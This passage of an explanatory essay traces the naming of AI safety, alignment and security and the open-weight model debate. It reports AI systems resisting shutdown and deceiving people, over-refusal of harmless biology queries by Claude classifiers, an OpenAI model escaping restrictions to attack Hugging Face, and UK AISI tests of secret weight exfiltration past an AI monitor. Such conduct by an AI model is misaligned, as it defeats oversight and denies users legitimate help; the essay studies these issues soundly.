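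The strongest objections came from people whose concerns the new name left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argued that putting the most advanced models into military systems could endanger national security because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

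Krueger, a former research director at the institute, wrote in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that people had "conflated" AI safety with "wokeness", and that the Trump administration and technology interests were using the confusion to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thought companies had made this easier, because racial and gender bias were major targets of their first safety work on language models. Later studies found the models biased against conservatives, which in his view should have made bias a concern for both parties. He believed the confusion had led to "some rebranding as 'AI security'", but he wasn't sure how well the tactic had worked.

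The official texts only partly support Krueger's account. The British announcement fits it well, but Vance mentioned safety and censorship together without equating them, Lutnick blamed national security, and Trump blamed diversity policies. The three politicians shared hostility to the previous administration's language more than a clear theory that AI safety was censorship.

### Security against whom?

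The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that the new word leaves out failures that involve no attacker. People talk about the safety of things that may be faulty, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, and about security when they fear an attack. An AI system might fail on its own, for instance while running an electricity grid or a financial market. The center, an advocacy group in Washington, compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about who flies an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. It pointed out that AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down. But it told American policymakers not to waste time on the choice of word, so long as their institute studied both kinds of danger.

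"Security" fits the request for help with a pathogen better than any earlier name did. It covers the request however many people might die, because somebody intends to do harm. It doesn't cover the erotic story. The agent that resists shutdown, one of the field's original worries, is harder to fit. It can still count as a security problem if one treats the AI itself as the attacker, as a LessWrong commenter did in the remark "the boat is thinking".

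Kyle allowed for this possibility, telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Although he had just removed the word "safety", he based this on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### What the institute went on to study

After the renaming, the institute studied risks from AI systems themselves as well as from human attackers. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes teams for cyber misuse and crime, but also one for autonomous systems, which studies whether models could get around the measures meant to control them. The team borrows safety engineering methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards to the failures that could cause it.

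One of its projects studied whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The researchers broke that ability down into smaller ones and built 50 tasks to test them. In one task, a model has to do a legitimate job while secretly copying out a model's trained parameters, and a second AI watches for signs of the theft. The team also planned to test whether an AI could insert weaknesses into a developer's code without its human monitors noticing. Security practices fit these problems quite well because the suspected intruder is the AI, but they are less suited to an accidental malfunction in a power grid.

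Another team at the institute still has "alignment" in its name. Its members wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that they are concerned about AI systems pursuing a harmful course of action by themselves, outside human control, and that no known technical remedy is reliable beyond AGI. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for such research, with more than £15 million. Support had reached £27 million by the time UK AISI announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

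Ministers defended this work too. The government wrote that a loss of control over advanced AI "warrants close attention" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* under the heading "Artificial Intelligence: Safety". Transformer's prediction that the institute would concentrate on catastrophe has therefore proved more accurate than the fear that it would study only crimes committed by people, though fraud and similar crimes remain a large part of its work.

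### Where "safety" survived

Transformer also predicted that people would hear "much less about 'AI safety'" and that other governments would follow Britain. This was mostly wrong. The Alignment Project lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute and an AI Safety Institute in the Australian government among its backers. The International AI Safety Report has kept its name. In November 2026, an American technology coalition was asking the next Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

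France returned to the word "safety" in Paris, where Vance had dismissed it. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States did not sign. Because the title used both words, the signatories did not have to decide whether the danger came from attackers or from the AI.

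Campaigners also kept using "safe" when they meant safe from catastrophe. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Such a mixed group could evidently use "safe" without anyone thinking they wanted Anthropic's chatbot to refuse more requests.

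### "Super intelligence" in official names

By November 2026 the American center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which also said its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press story, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both headlines called it a center for AI safety, more than a year after the government had dropped the phrase, presumably because editors thought readers would understand it better than the official name.

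Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used "superintelligence" for a possible cause of extinction, but the center's title makes it sound like a goal. Diplomats use the word in a sense closer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, the Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), called for AI to remain "always under human control".

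Not every official mention of superintelligence reflects a fear of extinction. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) is about human involvement in military decisions, and "SI" in its headline seems to mean little more than "AI". Still, governments that were removing "safety" from official names had begun to talk about controlling the most powerful systems. They could also do this without distinguishing "safety" from "security". The Center for AI Policy noted that Chinese uses *ānquán* for both.

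### Could the field call itself "AI security"?

The British institute now has "security" in its name, but its researchers mostly don't use the word for their subject. They call their fund the Alignment Project, and the institute lists "alignment", "control" and "autonomy" among its research areas. This is partly because "AI security" already means protecting AI systems from hackers. Britain has a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research, and its National Cyber Security Centre is also responsible for AI.

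Outsiders who hear "AI security" will probably think of hackers or weapons. That is better than thinking of offensive language, and a minister who thinks of a pathogen understands an important part of the work. But the word "security" doesn't suggest an AI that resists shutdown, and it covers fraud as well as mass death. Kyle needed several more sentences to explain that a model might be dangerous by itself.

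"Security" was the only one of the names backed by an explicit denial of censorship. Yet Lutnick had shown that someone could make the same charge against security, and the institute does influence what chatbots refuse. Its staff worked with other parts of government to compile questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. They put the questions to various models and used another model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute tells developers where their refusal training has gaps, so that models will refuse such requests more consistently.

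Kyle instructed the institute to test models "open or closed", and its researchers are exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material made with open-source models. Few people would call that research censorship, but many Stable Diffusion users called the filter in version 2.0 censorship even though Mostaque gave a similar reason for it.

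## How did open-model communities receive the new names?

People who build and modify open-weight models argued a lot about "alignment" but wrote very little about the words meant to replace it. Their views survive mainly in blog posts and forum threads. Searching these for "alignment" or "superalignment" turns up people who care about the words but misses those who download models and never post. The posts are therefore good evidence of what positions people held and why, but not of how common each position was.

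### What Hartford meant by "alignment"

Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of open-weight chatbots, explained why in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He used "alignment" to mean whatever stops a chatbot from explaining how to cook methamphetamine or build a bomb. Many open chatbots of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers, including refusals, so they had also learned when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford wrote that a model trained this way "learns alignment." He thought these chatbots had picked up a liberal and progressive bias in the same way.

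One of his examples was a request to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer in the training data was a refusal to assist with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage".

Hartford accepted some alignment, calling it "unarguably a good thing" for a public chatbot to resist dangerous questions and noting that this protects the company legally and politically. But he thought a novelist should be able to write about murderers, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved a model of their own. He wanted "composable alignment", in which people start from a model with no built-in rules and add the ones they choose. He also argued from ownership, saying "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster toasts when he wants it to, and he objected to a model on his own machine deciding whether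 to answer him.

A reader asked him how he could recognise a biased answer without substituting his own bias. This is a fair objection to his claim about politics, but not to his complaint about refusals, which are easier to identify.

Hartford never mentions extinction, but his argument from ownership is close to what Christiano meant by alignment. An agent that resists being shut down would break Hartford's rule far more seriously than a chatbot that won't write an erotic story. He does disagree with the catastrophe researchers about the pathogen. Hartford argued that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one, and that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife. That works for a knife because one person with a knife can hurt only a limited number of people, but it works much less well for a disease that could kill millions,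 since punishing the person responsible can't undo the harm.

Others used "alignment" as Hartford did. He asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, adding that his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct". The rebuttal defines "alignment" as ethical guidelines and constraints built into the model. *Dolphin Mixtral*, a December 2023 article on the news site DailyAI, describes one of Hartford's later models as a version of a French company's model "with its alignment completely removed", and explains "aligned" as "prevented from generating harmful outputs".

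### Andreessen's history of the words

Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, did know one of the new names. In June 2023 the firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, on why people shouldn't fear the technology. Andreessen (2023) wrote that the terminology had recently changed from "AI safety", used by people who feared that AI would literally kill everyone, to "AI alignment", used by people worried about societal harms. He wrote that the original group was frustrated by this and now advocated "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that "has not yet been widely adopted but is at least clear".

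His history is oversimplified, because catastrophe researchers had chosen the word "alignment" themselves and were still using it. When he asks whose values AI is supposed to align with, he even links to a page on human values by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction. But he had understood that "notkilleveryoneism" was meant to separate work on catastrophe from chatbot censorship.

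He called the fear of extinction a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also thought that people who held this fear had no testable hypothesis. On harmful content, he accepted that every society restricts some speech, such as incitement to violence. But he argued from his experience of social media that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists keep demanding that it cover more. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make the dispute over restricting its output more important than any earlier dispute about censorship.

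In his essay, Andreessen compared AI regulation to the prohibition of alcohol. He called the sincere reformers "Baptists" and the people who profit from a ban "bootleggers". In AI, the Baptists believe in an existential risk, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was American banking reform after 2008, which was meant to break up the biggest banks and, he wrote, left them much larger. He wanted "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". If he is right about the bootleggers, a clearer name can show that the Baptists are sincere without stopping companies from using them.

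The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that the people worried about AI were clearly not the people who wanted speech codes for social media. Yudkowsky, he wrote, "ain't exactly woke". Like Andreessen, Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had called his opponents a cult instead of answering them. He added that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own, although he stood to get richer if AI succeeded. Jacobs's first point is his best, because it corrects a factual mistake. His complaint about the cult is a little harsh, since Andreessen did argue that AI is no threat because it isn't alive. That argument is weak, because a chess program isn't alive either and still plays to win.

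### People who needed no new name

Some people in the free-software world made the distinction without special terms. In May 2023, readers of LWN, a news site for Linux and free-software developers, discussed a leaked Google memo about competition from open-source AI. In *Much ado about censored*, ekj (2023) wrote that there are very different ways of "holding back" an AI. One is to reduce the risk that a system improves itself until it becomes "the new master of earth". Another is to make ChatGPT refuse any topic that a large corporation judges bad for its shareholders. ekj thought good open-source models would limit the second kind, because users could leave a company whose AI was too restricted.

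This is the response Christiano had hoped for. But another reader, roc, replied that there was "a lot of stuff in between", such as requests for help with making poison or hacking all the world's computers. Companies refuse these requests because they are controversial, but the tasks are also possible building blocks for an AI that takes over the world. The reader found it awkward that anyone had to decide where to put the guardrails but still wanted them, and remarked that many people who fear corporate guardrails aren't much happier about government ones. The two commenters agreed about the extremes, but none of the new names settles the cases in between.

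### Power as the real danger

Other supporters of open models took catastrophe seriously but thought restricting the models could cause it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that if governments restrict access to powerful models, some people will still train their own or obtain one through blackmail, bribery or theft. The most powerful technology would then belong only to those with enormous resources or few scruples, who could become more powerful than any state. He warned that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation, and that centralising AI "in the name of 'safety'" could undo the gains of the Enlightenment.

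Like the fears of Critch and Krueger, Howard's argument is about what happens to society, not about a single machine with bad goals. It doesn't require anyone to be insincere, but it does depend on whether spreading a powerful technology helps defenders as much as attackers. In a discussion on Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, a reader listed people's reasons for firmly supporting open weights. Some don't believe models will ever become that dangerous. Some don't accept that attack is easier than defence in biology or cybersecurity, so they would rather give the power to everyone than to a few. Others expect developers to find safeguards that survive later modification. These are all predictions, and people who accept the word "existential" can still disagree about all of them.

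A more cynical view is that companies talk about catastrophe to keep others out. After OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, a commenter on a programmers' forum recalled that Altman had warned of an existential risk to humanity and wanted to restrict others' access to the technology. The commenter concluded that the company was now big enough to "end that charade". The commenter has some grounds to doubt OpenAI's sincerity, because a company that believes its own warnings has little reason to deny resources to the team working on them. But the neglect isn't evidence against the danger itself, and Leike resigned over it because he thought the danger was real.

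Someone else in that discussion called the group "the team that makes sure we don't kill everyone" and thought OpenAI had sent a bad message whether or not its fears were justified. That description is almost a plain-English version of "notkilleveryoneism", though the person wasn't promoting any name.

### What people wrote about superalignment

A user called Blaed (2023) reposted OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of the team to a forum for free and open-source AI on Lemmy, a Reddit-like network. Blaed found it interesting that OpenAI would admit how close the breakthroughs might be, and hoped that everyone could benefit. The post received only 8 points. In a larger technology community on the same network, a reader who had been cynical about alignment a year earlier was beginning to feel "legitimate hope".

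The objection in Blaed's thread came from a user called Entropius, who argued that if an AI ever became sapient, making it work for people would be slavery, and that OpenAI's plans for superalignment showed it had no intention of ever freeing such an AI. This had nothing to do with censorship. Entropius understood the name and objected to what it described, an AI that reliably follows human intent.

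Programmers on Hacker News, a widely read technology forum, left 201 comments on the experiment by Burns and colleagues that December. In the top comment in one copy of the thread, a user doubted that language models will ever become AGI. The commenter argued that a model trained only on whether it rained, without data on air currents, can't predict the weather, and that human writing is likewise only the output of human intelligence. Someone who believes this has no reason to care whether the work is called alignment, superalignment or anything else. The position was reasonable in 2023 but is much harder to hold now, given what models trained largely on human writing have since learned to do.

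### People who work on both

EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers, has published open models partly because it worries about catastrophe. Its members argue that researchers can't make AI safe without access to its inner workings. Leahy, the critic of OpenAI's superalignment plan, was one of the group's co-founders, and he is far from the stereotype of the open-source developer who laughs at extinction.

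Hartford's list of base models from which people make chatbots included EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia. EleutherAI built Pythia so that researchers could study how models learn during training. Anyone with a spare graphics card can also turn it into an uncensored chatbot, and no licence or name can make it useful only to researchers.

In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the British AI Security Institute, including Casper, published *Deep Ignorance*, which offers a partial solution. They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, so that the finished open-weight model lacked the knowledge rather than refusing to share it. Even a good deal of further training on such text failed to teach it the material, and the filtering had little effect on its performance on unrelated tasks. The model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Yitz had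 recommended the same method for images, and Stability AI had used it on nudity, but this filter removed material about biological threats, which few hobbyists will miss.

Some writers on open models wanted more conventional safeguards too. Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* criticized developers for releasing models with a warning that they could produce harmful outputs, and gave one of Hartford's models as an example. It argued that people would deploy these models anyway once they were capable enough, and suggested adding tests of "bias, fairness, or alignment" to the public leaderboards that rank open models. These writers used words like "alignment" much as the companies did.

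### What "alignment" means there now

The new names have not replaced "alignment" in these communities, where the older word has kept the meaning Hartford gave it. Nous Research, which publishes the popular Hermes series of open-weight models, described Hermes 3 in its 2024 technical report as "neutrally-aligned". The company meant that the model should follow its instructions without adding its own moral views, a sense of alignment in which refusing is a failure.

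In 2025, Nous built a test called RefusalBench for Hermes 4. It consists of requests that leading models usually turn down, and a model scores higher for answering more of them. Nous reversed the scoring, so that refusals counted as correct, in three of the 32 categories: harm to children, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. These exceptions cover familiar harms to individuals but not weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which a catastrophe researcher would probably have put first.

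The Reboot essay that calls all alignment censorship is the most developed political version of this usage. Its author was writing about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models avoid subjects the Chinese government dislikes, and argued that American companies do something similar under a kinder name. People usually justify alignment by the danger that models or their users will become too powerful. The author thought this left out the growing power of the companies that make the models and of the states that pressure them. The point about DeepSeek is hard to answer if "alignment" means shaping what a model will say, because a model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square is then as well aligned as one that won't discuss pathogens.

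Researchers who warn against uncensored models also often merge the two meanings of "safety". They describe refusal training as protection against autonomous AI that might disrupt infrastructure or the military, and they say that undoing this training removes "safety constraints". If "safety" covers both insults and attacks on a power grid, a hobbyist who wants a model that will insult people has good reason to distrust the word.

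### The fight over SB 1047

Even if everyone understood the difference between preventing catastrophe and censoring chatbots, many people who fear a catastrophe would still want limits on releasing the weights of the most capable models, because a release is permanent. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models value this permanence because no company can take the model away from them.

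In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that was almost an experiment in separating catastrophe from content policy. Nothing in it concerned erotic stories, slurs or political bias. It applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The "critical harms" it was meant to prevent included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage; and comparable harm by an AI acting with little human oversight.

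Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and be able to shut a model down. These duties are ordinary, if expensive, for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but much harder for one that publishes the weights. A company that does so can't switch off copies on other people's computers or know what strangers will train the model to do.

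Legislators changed the bill to meet these objections. Under the new version, developers would have to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would be responsible for the result. The original developer would still have to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications. Hartford's models were far too small for the bill to cover, but he depended on large companies such as Meta giving away the models he started from, and cautious lawyers at those companies might have stopped the releases.

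Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, as his essay would suggest. So did Meta and OpenAI, which makes the bill a poor example of big companies using regulation to shut out small ones. More tellingly, EleutherAI, which already understood existential risk, joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in writing to legislators with concerns about the bill's effect on open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a law based on models' size and cost could give people false confidence, since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

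The two sides still disagree about what the bill would have done. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), argues that it would not have meaningfully restricted open models, and complains that its opponents treat it as an "Original Sin" that they blame on everyone in AI safety. He is probably right about most open models in 2024, but the bill's opponents were worried about the largest ones and about what later regulators might do with the same powers.

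### The dispute since then

The argument returned in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese labs accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

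The signers claimed the word "safety" for their own side, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). They also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can break into them and outsiders can't detect some of their failures. According to Yang Chen's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, they thought that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models would make these risks worse. This is a sound argument for letting outsiders inspect a model, but a weaker one for publishing it. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company can let researchers examine a model's parameters without putting them on the internet, though he conceded that the parameters might still leak.

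OpenAI and Google signed within days, although Axios had just described OpenAI as united with Anthropic against open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only leading lab to refuse. In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models as a category, and that it wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, "open and closed". He worried that an AI might soon help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

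David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to "regulatory capture", the same argument Andreessen made about bootleggers. Amodei answered that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal". He added that a ban wouldn't stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The same suspicion applies to supporters of open models. Nvidia sells chips, and people need more of them when models are free. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the initial signers sold access to a closed frontier model.

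Amodei's position sounds neutral but can't be in practice, because an equal test for open and closed models could amount to a ban on some of the open ones. The developer of a closed model that fails a safety test can add a filter and try again. That won't help if an open model fails because it contains too much information about viruses, since users can remove the filter. Unless the developer can train a model without that information, the only remedy is not to publish.

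Mowshowitz openly accepts this conclusion. He thinks no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may always publish any open model. He calls sufficiently advanced open models unsafe in a way that "nothing can fix", though he admits that the dangerous level of capability has turned out to be higher than he expected. That admission matters because hobbyists have noticed that, after years of warnings about open models, the disasters haven't come. He also thinks most advocates of open weights don't expect AI to become much more capable, and he would like them to say so more explicitly. Howard's essay is an exception, since it is about models powerful enough to rival a state.

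The policy analyst Dean Ball called the debate "a repeat of SB 1047 discourse", except that many of the risks were now real. He was referring to an incident that month in which an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, the site where most open models are published. Ball wrote that the most revealing division in AI policy was between people who thought the open-weights letter was the week's most important event and people who thought the attack was. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the developer Simon Willison set beside the open-weights letter. Its signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had signed the open-weights letter days before.

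Congress has since received two bills. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, as California now does under a milder law that followed SB 1047. The first analysis Mowshowitz saw concluded that the bill would not kill open source but condemned it anyway, because a regulator could later change the thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down the models they host. It exempts open-weight models, because nobody can build a switch that reaches every copy. If an agent built on an open model resisted being shut down, the law would not apply to whoever had published the model.

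## Can a new name separate work that itself produces refusals?

The people who proposed new names for the field all assumed that preventing an AI catastrophe and policing what chatbots say are different jobs. That is true for much of the field, but one way to prevent a catastrophe is to make chatbots refuse certain requests, and the people who do that work can't truthfully say it is unrelated to refusals.

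### The case for two jobs

The LessWrong commenter who wanted to draw the line at killing argued that "don't kill everyone" has a more stable meaning than "don't say mean things", and that the two rules lead to different engineering. Unlike a rule about insults, a rule against helping to cause mass death doesn't have to be revised whenever manners or politics change, so a company avoids giving somebody a new grievance with each revision.

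*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, also supports separation, though its writer has little sympathy for the argument about extinction. It describes training chatbots on human preferences as product development and calls focus groups the original RLHF. Companies train for "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty", which are sensible qualities in a product. The writer also thinks this training mostly changes how a chatbot sounds. When asked to describe a female Asian student whose name started with M, ChatGPT named her "Mei Ling" and Claude named her "Mei Chen", and both made her shy, studious and diligent, so a ban on slurs had not removed the stereotype. Two prompts prove little, but Leike had the same worry about more capable systems, which might learn to satisfy the people rating them without becoming trustworthy. The writer concludes that making a chatbot acceptable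 and preventing extinction are "simply different problems".

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion disagreed, arguing that if engineers can't stop a model from swearing when a user tries to make it swear, they probably can't stop it from destroying the planet either. On this view, a user who fails to get an insult out of a chatbot has seen alignment working. The argument is reasonable, since engineers who can't enforce a trivial rule shouldn't expect to enforce a vital one. But they learn much less from successfully enforcing the trivial rule, because a chatbot that avoids swearing has no reason to deceive anyone about it.

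### Casper's case against separation

Casper made a fuller case in his December 2022 reply to Christiano's post about the backlash. He gave three reasons why work on near-term problems matters, in areas such as self-driving cars, search engines, weapons, unemployment and the misuse of image generators.

His first reason was that harms short of extinction matter too. His second was that people who solved near-term problems would learn things they could use later. To make self-driving cars safe, engineers need methods for noticing when a system has met something unfamiliar. To make a good recommender system, such as one that picks videos, they have to find out what people want rather than what they seem to want. Casper expected near-term regulation to be useful later too. Rules about discriminatory software or the misuse of image generators would establish what counts as harm and how a victim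 can seek redress, and the resulting bureaucracy might later slow the release of more dangerous systems.

Third, Casper thought that people who worry about extinction had made needless enemies by dismissing people who worry about present harms, when the two groups had many of the same opponents. He called it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that these dismissals were a bigger source of backlash than the one Christiano feared. His evidence was much thinner than that phrase suggests. He mentioned some negative press and a number of recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt that the field had dismissed them.

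One commenter drew the opposite lesson. If the people worth influencing are the engineers who build AI, the commenter argued, researchers on existential safety should keep their distance from near-term campaigners, because many of those engineers see the campaigners as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". The commenter suggested starting by putting less effort into good relations with them. Casper and the commenter had different audiences in mind, and both may have been right about their own, since a researcher may lose an ally in a university by dismissing work on bias or an ally at an AI company by endorsing it.

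Casper's second reason is his best, but it doesn't make the two kinds of work the same. A researcher who cares only about extinction can test a method on rude chatbots because rudeness is easy to measure, but outsiders see only the test. His point about law may even make the suspicion of censorship worse. Casper welcomed rules on image generators partly because they could become a foundation for rules on more dangerous systems. Coming from someone on the other side, that hope could seem to confirm Andreessen's fear that any system for restricting speech would keep growing.

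### The three cases again

Whether the chatbot writes the erotic story is a matter of content policy alone. The decision doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe, so someone who works on catastrophic risk can leave it to the company, as Christiano did.

The agent that resists shutdown is a problem only of controlling the AI. A person gives an instruction and the machine doesn't follow it, which is the reverse of what people who dislike refusals complain about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the two kinds of danger separately, with a long part on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue harmful aims of their own, and a separate threshold for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. Its protections include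 monitoring what the models do, running them in closed-off environments and reviewing the code they submit, none of which requires refusing customers' questions.

The separation isn't perfect even here. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into a server to finish its task will also stop it when the user wants the task done that way. But that user is asking for help with an attack, which makes it a case of misuse.

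In the case of the pathogen, the problem may be that the AI is perfectly obedient. The Gradient's essay points out that an AI which tries to do what a person wants is dangerous if "a bad actor may have a 'bad intent'". To prevent a catastrophe, the developer has to override the user. One can still call the chatbot aligned with the company, but the user gets a refusal either way. This also limits the commenter's argument about engineering, because someone who wants to stop AI from killing everyone needs a chatbot that can decline requests on a few subjects.

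### How Anthropic refuses the pathogen question

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a new set of protections, described in *Activating ASL3 protections*. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, so the name includes the old word "safety". The company requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it turned the protections on early so that it could improve them before it needed them.

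Anthropic had trained its earlier models to refuse dangerous requests of this kind. It now added classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. The classifiers learn from artificial examples based on a written list of rules, which the company calls a constitution. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

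Anthropic meant to block only extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, and only where that help went beyond what people could already do without a language model. The restriction does not cover sex, insults or politics. Anthropic did not aim to hide single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, though it admitted that the classifiers might sometimes do so. It also gave some users access to models without these classifiers.

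The protections also covered the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without the classifiers. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a file as large as the weights slow to steal. To prevent one kind of catastrophe, Anthropic thus both refused some users and guarded its weights more closely. These measures are among those that supporters of open models most object to, and Anthropic's reason for them fits every definition of catastrophic risk.

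### What the refusals cost

Anthropic has published error rates for these classifiers, so outsiders can check how narrow they are in practice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's defences from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. In the newer version, a check that needs little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, instead of refusing at once. Over a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimated that it increased computing by about 1%.

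In a million harmless queries, the first version would add 3,800 wrong refusals, while the second would make 500. Both rates are low, but the refusals aren't spread evenly. Suppose one harmless query in a hundred is about biology or chemistry, and all the wrong refusals are among those. The second version would then refuse 5% of them, so a biologist who asked twenty questions a day would be refused about once a day, while a novelist might never be.

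Something like this happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When its safeguards triggered, the system passed the query to an older, less capable model, an event Anthropic calls a fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because a session can contain many queries and the figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block.

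The average also hid a near-total block on biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that at launch the company diverted almost all biology queries, which became a running joke. Anthropic did this because, in its own tests, the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift", including abilities they could not find elsewhere. Biology questions are also hard to sort into safe and dangerous ones. To develop a live vaccine, researchers have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

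In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mostly to the benefit of people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Safeguards still blocked some work in virology and toxicology. A reduction of that size means that most of the queries Anthropic had been diverting were ones it later judged safe to answer.

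### Scientists on both sides of the filter

In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), scientists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick complain that the leading models often refuse "mundane biology questions". They found Claude inconsistent as well as strict. One version refused to explain the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week.

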